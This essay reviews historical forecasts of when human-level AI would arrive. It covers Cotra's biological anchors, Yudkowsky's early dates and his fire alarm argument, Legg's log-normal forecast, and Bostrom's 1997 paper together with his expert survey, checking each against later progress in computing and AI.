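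In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. One reason was that she had been imagining a system that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, including scientific research, but now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since that would quickly lead to the rest. She also thought a model could learn programming with short horizons, and she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would do almost all AI research by the end of that year, and she expected the best models at the year's end to manage software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. By February she thought the 24-hour estimate was much too low.

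### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who had been arguing about such forecasts since the 1990s, wrote his 2021 critique as a dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and some invented opponents. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the computing power available. As knowledge grows, the computing power required falls, and human-level AI arrives when the available hardware meets that requirement. Nobody can plot how the requirement will fall, and Yudkowsky thought the brain was no help in estimating it, because evolution built brains by such different methods.

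Yudkowsky compared forecasting from the brain's computing power to forecasting from its energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is worthless, and he expected them to use computation just as differently. He also noticed that Cotra's median estimate was thirty years away, as Platt's law predicts for all such forecasts.

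Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates for human-level AI were probably too late, because researchers would find cheaper methods long before they could afford the one she described. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy objects that an estimate can't be both uninformative and too late. Yudkowsky partly accepts this and separates the two claims. He says the brain comparison gives very little information about the date, and that his reasons for expecting AI sooner are unrelated to it.

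A colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy replied that the report was best read as a rough upper limit. He argued that once developers can afford an expensive method that would probably work, someone will probably have built the system by then, either that way or more cheaply. Yudkowsky answered that the expensive method might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to brain size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. The colleague also thought Platt's law fitted the record less neatly than Yudkowsky suggested, and pointed out that people who used the report reached very different dates. The colleague's own median was 40 years away, while others gave 15 years or less.

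The reply about upper limits is better than the analogy with watts, at least on the evidence since 2021. Developers have kept making models more capable by using more computation to train them, whereas more electricity helps only by powering more computation. Models have also gone far beyond GPT-3, though partly through new methods such as training them to reason at length before they answer. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that no change of method since then has been large enough to overturn Cotra's framework.

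Yudkowsky's argument about the brain itself was stronger. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure and years went by without human-level AI, and GPT-3 used a lifetime's worth of computation without human-level results, so neither number marked a threshold. But his claim that this kind of forecast "never works" was too strong for the evidence in 2021. Moravec's 2010 date had proved wrong, but Kurzweil's 2029 and Cotra's 2052 had not arrived, and still haven't.

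### What the growth in training shows

Cotra's inputs are easier to check than her conclusion. Alexander draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared a later version of her model with data from Epoch AI. Both versions assumed that effective computation, which counts improvements in method as well as hardware, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The forecasts for spending and the price of computing were fairly close. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected it to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but it made training about three times as efficient. She had based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

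Growth by twelve powers of ten takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into the later model, the model's predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The 2030 date is a new forecast made with five more years of data, and it does not show that the original method worked.

The same rates allow a rough test of the anchors. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ operations in 2020, growth of 10.7-fold a year would bring the largest training runs of 2026 to the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. That is slightly more than the 10²⁹ for a network of brainlike power trained with a one-second horizon. The best models of 2026 still can't do many of the things people do, so one second was probably too short. A one-hour horizon would need 3.6 × 10³² operations, which the same growth would reach in 2029 if money, chips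 and new ideas kept coming at that pace.

Computers have also matched human abilities in a different order from the one Moravec expected. They can now prove theorems, as he predicted, but they can also handle much of conversation, which he grouped with movement and hand-eye coordination as the hardest abilities to match. Robots still lag well behind people in movement and hand-eye coordination. A single figure for the whole brain's computing power cannot predict this order, because it implies that the computing power for every human ability will become affordable at the same time.

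Some forecasters no longer base their estimates on the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead estimates the computation needed for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from the length of the coding tasks that models can already complete. This method still depends on a guess about how long a task such an AI must be able to handle. According to Alexander, the group guesses that AI will start seriously improving itself once it can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months.

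## Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, 1996 to 2011

At 17, Yudkowsky made a forecast based on the brain's computing power, a method he would attack 25 years later. Over the next few years he replaced it with earlier dates, then stopped giving dates. Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand who later co-founded DeepMind, published a forecast in 2009 and has barely changed it since.

### The halving series

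On 16 November 1996 Yudkowsky argued with Robin Hanson on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Hanson had suggested that intelligence might become so much harder to improve that even smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that faster computers alone were enough to make progress accelerate. Computing power was doubling every two years, he reasoned, so once machines did the research it should double every two subjective years, meaning years as the machines experience them. Machines running twice as fast would get through two subjective years in one calendar year, so the next doubling would take only one calendar year. Two days later Yudkowsky announced an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, which made the same argument to a wider audience.

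Much as in Solomonoff's model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first comes two years after machines match human researchers, so the total time in years is

S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Everything after the first term is a half-size copy of the whole series, so the sum S equals 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4 years. After ten doublings, the machines would be 1,024 times faster, and 34 hours of the four years would be left. The eleventh doubling would take 17 hours, but nobody can build new hardware that fast, which is also a problem for Solomonoff's model.

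Yudkowsky calculated a date from the computing speeds of the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), which copies the text from Yudkowsky's website, gives the date as 2021. The *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the same date for the essay. Counting back four years puts human-level machines in 2017.

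The series converges only if later doublings are not much harder than earlier ones. Suppose each doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. The machines doing the work are twice as fast, so it takes k/2 times as long, and the total is 2/(1 − k/2) years if k is below 2. With k at 1.5, the total rises from four years to eight. With k at 2, every doubling takes two years, as it did when people did the research, and the series never converges. Hanson made this point, and Yudkowsky was wrong to say that faster machines could keep up with a task no matter how its difficulty grew.

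Hanson answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, denied that computing power was doubling steadily, arguing that the speed at which computers could access memory was hardly rising.

Yudkowsky gave up the calculation in September 1998. He told the list that he had meant it to illustrate explosive growth, and that it did not describe a plausible situation. He saw no justification for extending the doubling time forever or for assuming that machines would have exactly human abilities. He still thought the scenario was, if anything, too slow, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed.

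### Earlier and earlier dates

In October 1997 Yudkowsky wrote that the most probable year was now 2008, a date he reached by extrapolating the change in forecasts. He recalled that the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020 between 1980 and 1995, or one year earlier for every year that passed. The time remaining was therefore shrinking by two years annually, so the 25-year gap in 1995 would close in twelve and a half years. He called this his "oddest calculating method yet", but found it strangely compelling.

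Hal Finney, another list member, objected that the Singularity always seemed to stay 20 to 30 years away, as in Platt's law. He also doubted that anyone in 1980 had forecast 2035. Yudkowsky cited a calculation by Moravec from memory and was unsure whether it dated from 1980 or 1984. Even if he remembered it correctly, two forecasts are too few to establish a trend, and a trend in forecasters' beliefs is poor evidence of how machines will progress.

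His later statements mix forecasts with targets and with claims about what he could do himself.

| When he wrote | What he said | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | He could build a transhuman AI within five years, given a Manhattan Project and a computer as powerful as the brain | Conditional forecast |
| September 1999 | 2020 if other researchers do it; he would like 2005 | Forecast and wish |
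| 1999 to 2000 | 2010, or preferably 2005 | Target |
| January 2001 | About 2008, with a range up to 2020 | Forecast |
| January 2002 | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Forecast |

The 2010 target comes from *The Plan to Singularity*, in which Yudkowsky said it was not the most likely date. He thought people had to build a self-improving AI by about then to have a good chance of doing so before nanotechnology arrived, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. At this stage he wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, and he came to fear AI itself as the danger only later.

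In January 2001 Yudkowsky said he now expected the Singularity so soon mainly because he believed he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He argued that neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so the brain needs enormous numbers of them to do in parallel what a fast computer could do with far fewer operations in sequence. He added that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

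The same cut reduces Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ ops to between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹, which a few dozen home computers could supply in 2001. Hardware that fast has been cheap for more than twenty years, and nobody has built human-level AI on it. The first mistake was probably the bigger one, because he had a design he believed in but no working system to test it against.

All these forecasts have expired. The range that Yudkowsky gave in January 2002 lasted longest, until the end of 2020. His original date of 2021 was the least premature of his central dates. He later disowned the argument behind it, and each thing he thought he had learned since made his forecast less accurate.

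### Giving up dates

Yudkowsky later asked readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. He also explained that he had started with his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and widened it to 2005 to 2020, until an arrival outside the range seemed unlikely. The writer Kevin Kelly compiled a list of Singularity predictions that gave Yudkowsky's date as 2005, the earliest year in the range.

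By May 2006 Yudkowsky thought popular futurism was too far gone for him to fix. In 2008 he and Hanson debated at length, mainly about how fast machines would improve once they could redesign themselves. People can argue about that without knowing when machines will gain this ability. In an interview with Scientific American, Yudkowsky imagined a secret research project on an island, still working to "an unknown deadline".

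### The fire alarm argument

In October 2017 Yudkowsky turned this refusal into an argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, his answer to people who wanted to wait for a clear sign that AGI was near before working on its safety. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people need an alarm less as evidence of fire than as permission to react without looking foolish.

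He then argued that, with AGI, people will never get such permission. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. If the people closest to success could be so wrong, those further away have even less to go on. They judge how far away success is by how hard the work feels with present tools, but the tools improve. He estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks had barely managed about five years before.

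Impressive results do not settle how near AGI is, because the first feats machines achieve tend to be easier than people thought. Deep Blue's victory showed partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than many had assumed. Yudkowsky took the Go victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were more general, but he admitted that nobody knew whether it put AGI ten years away. He had made a similar point in an earlier passage, quoted in *Will AGI surprise the world?*, predicting that each new breakthrough would look to the public much like the last.

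Yudkowsky also described a conference at which famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another named scoring 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who knew what AI could not do for decades should have had a long list ready of things it could not do in the next two years.

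Yudkowsky's two historical cases are the weakest part of his argument, because he picked them for their surprising endings. He granted that many people who say "fifty years" are right, but he did not count how often. One reader replied that the lack of any visible sign of AGI is still weak evidence that it is not close. Another reader gave a better argument for his conclusion than the Wright brothers example. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up, the expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty just before the last roll. Similarly, if AGI needs an unknown discovery with a 5% chance of arriving each year, a rational forecaster will say "twenty years" every year until it happens.

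The argument has only partly held up. Yudkowsky expected that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid, but company directors and politicians now do so routinely. He was right that experts would not agree on a sign that AGI was near. He imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers. AI systems now write them, and experts still disagree about how much work remains.

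Yudkowsky has kept to this position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, treat the outcome of building superintelligence as much easier to predict than the date it arrives.

### Whether the early dates discredit him

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people were giving Yudkowsky's opinions too much weight. He cited examples of poor predictions, including Yudkowsky's forecasts that nanotechnology would cause extinction in the near future and that Yudkowsky's own team would build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel thought these examples showed a habit of making dramatic claims with too much confidence, and that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembled what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

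Some readers objected that Garfinkel was judging the adult Yudkowsky by the equivalent of a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that few teenagers start an organisation and work for years because of such a belief. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a stronger objection, that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that more cautious researchers look reliable mainly because they have made few big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but advised readers to correct for that and still take his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel later conceded that he had used the first examples that came to mind, and that he should have either argued more fully for his conclusion about deference or dropped it, but he stood by the charge of overconfidence.

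The old posts mostly support Garfinkel on dates. "Before 2010" is somewhat too definite, since the likelier part of the 2002 range ran to 2015, but in 2001 Yudkowsky dismissed 2025 as ridiculous, which left too little room for error. In his 2017 essay, he criticised researchers who thought AGI was far off because they could not see how to build it. He had made a similar mistake in 2001, when he thought AGI was close because he believed he could see how to build it.

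Ngo's objection matters more for Yudkowsky's other claims. Someone can be bad at predicting dates and still be right about what a superintelligence would do, and Yudkowsky's current warning does not depend on any of the years he once named.

### Legg's skewed forecast

Legg also expected human-level AI early in the century, but he published a probability distribution. AIgazine's *AGI Probability Forecast From 2009 Points to 2028 Timeline* describes the 2009 version as a curve that peaks near 2025, with an expected value of about 2028. On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he was again leaving the forecast unchanged. He gave a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, provided that "nothing crazy" happened, such as a nuclear war.

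In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The wait cannot be negative but can be very long, so the distribution rises steeply to a peak and then has a long tail of late dates. The mode is the most likely year. The median comes later because more than half of the probability lies beyond the peak. The mean comes later still because very late dates raise it, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

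Legg's two figures are enough to work out the rest. If m is the median wait and σ measures the spread, then

mode = m × e^(−σ²)

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean is 16. For a log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the mode is e^(1.5σ²). Setting this equal to 16/13 gives a σ² of about 0.138 and a median, m, of about 14.9 years, which falls around the end of 2026. The 10% point is in 2021 and the 90% point is in 2036.

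Legg was less sure in 2011, when an interviewer asked him for the same three points. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The later date for 90% matters most, since it allows 14 more years before a failure to arrive would count heavily against him. The website Boys Who Cried AI nevertheless lists his forecast as a failure and gives 2018, his 10% date, as the predicted arrival.

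In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg traced the reasons for his 2028 estimate back to about 2001. Reading Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would favor any learning method that could use them. This describes well what later happened with language models. Because Legg's reasoning drew on Kurzweil's, his 2028 and Kurzweil's 2029 are not independent estimates.

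In a 2011 interview, Legg called human-level AI "a rather vague term" and expected a machine to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. When the interviewer asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and carry its understanding from one game to another. He also named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", and put the chance that it would cause human extinction soon after reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

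In the 2011 blog post, Legg expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, researchers had separate programs for each ability but had not combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, with one network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and control a robot arm, though it did not handle sound. Legg was therefore about three years early, a much smaller error than any of Yudkowsky's.

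### The forecast for 2028

Legg now gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. By this he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects full AGI three to six years after that, which would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Frontier Voices, in its profile *Shane Legg*, dates the interview to December 2025 and says he has been consistent for sixteen years.

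Legg's forecast has changed more than it seems. On his 2011 curve, if human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the chance of its arriving by the end of 2028 would be only about 36%. To say 50% at that point, he must have become more optimistic since 2011 or now have an easier target in mind. Both are plausible, since AI has progressed quickly and "minimal AGI" leaves out exceptional abilities that some people would include in "human-level AI".

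Legg has proposed a demanding test for minimal AGI. A system would first have to pass a broad set of tasks that ordinary people can do. Teams of people would then spend months looking for a typical cognitive task that it fails, and it would qualify only if they found none. A robot's clumsiness would not matter, but a system that could not remember what it learned at work a month earlier would probably fail.

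We would learn little about Legg's judgement from what happens by 2028, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The later part of his distribution is easier to test. If no system can pass by 2036, the 90% forecast on his blog will have been wrong, though he could still point to the 2050 date he gave the interviewer.

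## Nick Bostrom, 1997 to 2014

In December 1997, Bostrom, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which made a case for superintelligence by about 2033. Yudkowsky and Legg, by contrast, each named years in which they expected human-level AI. A journal published Bostrom's paper in 1998, and over the next ten years he added four postscripts comparing its dates with events.

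### From the brain to a date

Bostrom used two estimates of the brain's computing power. For the higher one he took 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, assumed that every synapse carries 100 signals a second on average, and counted 5 bits of information in each signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this down to 10¹⁷ ops. The product is in bits per second, so it equals operations per second only if a computer uses one operation for each bit. If it used one for each signal, the answer would be 5 × 10¹⁶ ops. Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher than 10¹⁷ but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. His lower estimate was 10¹⁴ ops, which Moravec had worked out from the retina.

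The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² ops. It would have had to be about 67 times faster to reach the lower estimate and 67,000 times faster to reach the higher one, or roughly 6 and 16 doublings. Bostrom assumed that each doubling would take either 12 or 18 months.

| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's published dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
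| 10¹⁴ ops | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ ops | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ops | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | None given |

His published dates for the higher estimate are a year or two later than 10¹⁷ ops would give. They match 2.5 × 10¹⁷, so he seems to have rounded the printed figure but calculated the dates from the unrounded product. The extra year at the end of the lower range does not follow from his figures.

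Bostrom did not trust Moore's law beyond about 2012, and both dates for the higher estimate fall after that. For the later years he relied on technologies still in development, such as chips with more layers, new materials, and large numbers of moderately fast processors working together. He also thought progress could slow once the industry's spending on microchip research, already $20 to $30 billion a year, stopped growing.

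The lower estimate assumes that efficient programs can replace groups of neurons, but Bostrom admitted that programmers might not learn how to write them until someone had simulated a whole brain neuron by neuron. In that case, the first human-level AI would need the computing power given in the higher estimate, and a more efficient version would come later.

These dates were for the world's best supercomputer, and Bostrom thought AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for a machine as fast. Adding ten years to 2024 gives 2034, so in his slowest hardware case superintelligence would have arrived a year after his deadline, the end of the first third of the century, even if the software had been ready.

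### What the software still needed

Bostrom wanted a machine that learned as a child does. It would need a good learning method, a suitable starting network, and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could already supply. He did not expect programmers to write an intelligent program by hand. The best-known attempt to do so was CYC, whose staff had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb. In an early version of the paper, Bostrom (1997) wrote that if this were the only way forward, the view that strong AI would never happen "would not be absurd".

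Engineers usually trained neural networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to find how much each connection contributed to it. Bostrom thought that backpropagation worked well for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time rose too sharply for larger ones. The method also needed someone to supply the correct value for every output neuron, and he could not see how anyone would do that outside specialised tasks.

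Bostrom had more hope for Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. In the early version he called it "perfectly scaleable", because each change involves only two neurons. By 1998 he said only that it might scale better than backpropagation, and he thought the brain must also use other rules, such as learning from rewards. He suspected that the brain used as few as two or three rules and that scientists were "not very far from knowing" them.

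The starting network worried him more, because engineers would have to copy every circuit if evolution had built a separate, complicated one for each mental ability. Bostrom argued that the cortex is more flexible than that. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part learned to respond to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Like Good, he also pointed out that humans evolved from apelike ancestors too quickly for evolution to add much detailed circuitry.

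Bostrom made "a wild guess" that in about fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would know the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to use them, even if they did not understand it completely. His main reason was how much they had learned in the previous fifteen years, since computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982.

Later work overturned his judgement of backpropagation. In 2012, the year he had picked for neuroscience, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used it to train a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Developers also use it to train today's language models. Bostrom was right that the computation needed climbs steeply with network size, because a bigger network needs more work for each example and usually more examples. Doubling both the network's size and the amount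 of training text roughly quadruples the computation. Developers could afford this because graphics processors do the arithmetic cheaply and in parallel.

His other objection, about supplying the right answers, turned out to have a simple solution for language. When a model predicts the next word of an existing text, the text already contains the answer, so a few trillion words give a few trillion corrections.

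Bostrom looked to neuroscience for the learning method, but neuroscientists did not work out the brain's learning rules by 2012, and developers went ahead without them. The leading language models do not depend on Hebbian learning either. His broader view of what sort of software would work has held up well. A few general learning methods, applied to a flexible network, have produced abilities that programmers failed to write by hand, and developers now use much the same kind of network for text, pictures and sound.

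### The postscripts

In October 1998 Bostrom reported that the US government had ordered a 10-Tops machine for 2000, which was on or slightly ahead of schedule. By August 2000 he thought hardware was moving "somewhat faster than expected", because IBM planned to finish Blue Gene, a computer with more than 10¹⁵ ops, around 2005.

IBM's Blue Gene/L was slower than planned. In his October 2005 postscript, Bostrom gave its speed as 260 Tops, about a quarter of what he had expected. His 1997 extrapolation of Moore's law had given a range of 56 to 340 Tops for that month. Hardware was therefore towards the fast end of his original range, and he had been premature in announcing that it was ahead of schedule.

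He had already used the planned speed in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), where he assumed a "conservative" doubling time of two years and concluded that supercomputers would reach the higher brain estimate before 2019. That date follows if a machine reached 10¹⁵ ops in 2005, since the remaining hundredfold increase would take a little over 13 years. Starting from the 260 Tops that IBM achieved, supercomputers doubling in speed every two years would not have reached 10¹⁷ ops until the end of 2022. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ ops in June 2018 because speeds doubled faster than Bostrom had assumed, which made up for the lower starting speed.

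Summit also fits the dates in the original paper, 2015 to 2024. Between the 1.5 Tops of December 1997 and Summit, speeds doubled about every 15 months, the middle of the range Bostrom had allowed. Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, also within those dates. Bostrom was too pessimistic about how long AI researchers would have to wait for this much computing power. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in only a few months using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which takes more than 10¹⁸ operations a second.

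In the 2005 postscript, Bostrom also noted that supercomputers had passed the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, while general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. This was mildly disappointing for anyone who thought hardware was the main obstacle, though he did not expect the software until 2012.

By then he had a possible third estimate of the brain's computing power. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland had just begun a detailed simulation of 10,000 neurons from the cortex on a 22.8-Tops computer. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops. That corresponds to 10¹⁰ neurons, and the 10¹¹ he had used in 1997 would make the result ten times higher. He treated the number as a possible ceiling, since a detailed copy of the brain may simulate much that intelligence does not require. If engineers needed 2 × 10¹⁹ ops, the hardware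 would arrive between 8 and 11 years later than for 10¹⁷.

In the paper's last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom wrote that someone could also make a case against superintelligence arriving by 2033, and he put the probability that it would arrive by then below 50%. The website Boys Who Cried AI still lists the paper as a prediction that superintelligence will arrive in 2033.

A probability below one half is consistent with the paper's argument, which depends on several uncertain steps. If Bostrom had been 90% sure of the hardware, 60% sure of the software given the hardware, and 80% sure that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in time given both, the chance of all three would have been only 43%. But "less than 50%" could also mean 5%, so readers cannot tell how likely he thought the date was.

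In his 2000 essay, Bostrom wrote only that there was no good reason to dismiss the possibility of human-level AI within fifty years, a weaker claim about an easier target. He still expected the hardware to be ready well before 2050, but wrote that it was harder to analyse rigorously how long the software would take. He now described an alternative to learning the brain's principles, in which tiny machines would take apart a frozen brain and record every connection so that a computer could run a copy. This would work without anyone understanding thought, but the technology it requires still does not exist.

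### The state of the art in 2014

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described what machines could already do. They beat the best human players at checkers, backgammon, chess, Othello, Scrabble and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and equalled them at bridge. Speech recognition was good enough for him to dictate parts of the book, and machine translation was imperfect but useful. He called Google's search engine arguably the greatest AI system yet built. Nearly all of these systems were narrow. A chess program, for example, could only play chess.

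Go was the main board game in which people were still ahead of computers. The best programs had reached the level of a very strong amateur by 2012 and were improving by about one rank a year, so Bostrom thought they might beat the world champion "in about a decade". DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie a year later. The programs Bostrom had followed chose moves largely by playing out huge numbers of possible games. AlphaGo combined that kind of search with large neural networks, and no one could have predicted from the old rate of improvement how much the networks would help.

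Bostrom considered common sense and ordinary language much harder. Many researchers thought that understanding language as well as an adult was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Bostrom wrote that anyone who managed it would in all likelihood have solved everything else too, or be "a very short step" away. Language models have been able to discuss almost any text fluently for several years, but they still cannot do all of a person's intellectual work. Either the step is longer than he thought or the models do not yet understand language fully. There is no agreed test to tell which explanation is right, so his claim is less useful for judging how close human-level AI is.

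Bostrom's speculation about simple algorithms looks better. Chess had needed only a surprisingly simple algorithm, and he suggested that the same might be true of general reasoning, or of some ability central to programming. The basic method behind language models is simple to state, though expensive to carry out, and programming was among the first professional skills they learned.

In 1997 Bostrom based his whole software forecast on neural networks. When he wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), they were just starting to outperform other methods, but he treated them as one useful technique among many. In the book's survey of the field, he credited backpropagation with reviving them but said he did not mean to rank them above the others.

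### The expert survey

The book also reported a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. They sent their questions to four groups, and 170 of 549 people (31%) replied. The table gives each group's median estimates of the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
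| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The people at the AGI conferences had the earliest median for a 50% chance and were also the most likely to reply. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticizes the survey for this, noting that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts while 72 came from the AGI meetings. The median of a combined sample always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its groups, so without the AGI participants it would fall between 2048 and 2050, eight to ten years later than the published 2040.

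People who did not answer the questionnaire may have held different views from those who did. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, told the researchers that it was biased and "a waste of time". To check for this difference, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, chosen at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors. Three then answered. One gave a later 50% date than their group's median, and the other two gave earlier dates. The researchers found no sign that sceptics were less likely to reply, but with only three answers, the check was unlikely to find one.

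In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled a different sample, fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67% expected it to take more than 25 years, until after 2041. This fits the answers of the most-cited authors quite well. Their median estimate was only an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, with superintelligence coming later still.

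Müller and Bostrom also asked which lines of research would contribute most, and people could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. The last three together drove most of the progress of the next decade. Among the AGI participants, 46% chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into a computer, but none of the most-cited authors did. The approaches people chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

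The experts put the chance of superintelligence within two years of high-level machine intelligence at 10%, and within thirty years at 75%. The most-cited authors put these chances at 5% and 50%. On average, the whole group gave a 31% chance that the long-run result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity, and the most-cited authors gave 21%.

### Bostrom's own view of the dates

In the book, Bostrom thought the experts gave too little weight to late dates, and that a 10% chance of no human-level machine by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. He also thought superintelligence would follow human-level AI sooner than they expected. These two disagreements move the date of superintelligence in opposite directions, and he gave no numbers, so nobody can work out when he thought it would arrive. He concluded from the survey only that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by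 mid-century and some chance of coming much sooner or much later, which he called a weak conclusion.

This forecast was more cautious than the 1998 paper and has aged better than a single date would have. It is also very hard to prove wrong, because Bostrom's wording allows for human-level AI arriving in 2028, 2050 or 2110.

He has since become more certain that AI is advancing quickly. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes him as saying "It's all happening now" and that the world seems to be "on the track towards" AGI. In early 2026 he released a working paper on the best time to develop superintelligence. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes it as a mathematical case for cautious acceleration and a marked change from the book. The paper's argument is about when to build superintelligence, so it should not count as a forecast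 of when someone will.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, Bostrom agreed that superintelligence could emerge within a few years rather than decades, according to Shortform's summary, *#2525* (2026). This is still a claim about what could happen, so it is compatible with his 2008 estimate of a less than 50% probability of superintelligence by 2033, and also with a much higher probability.

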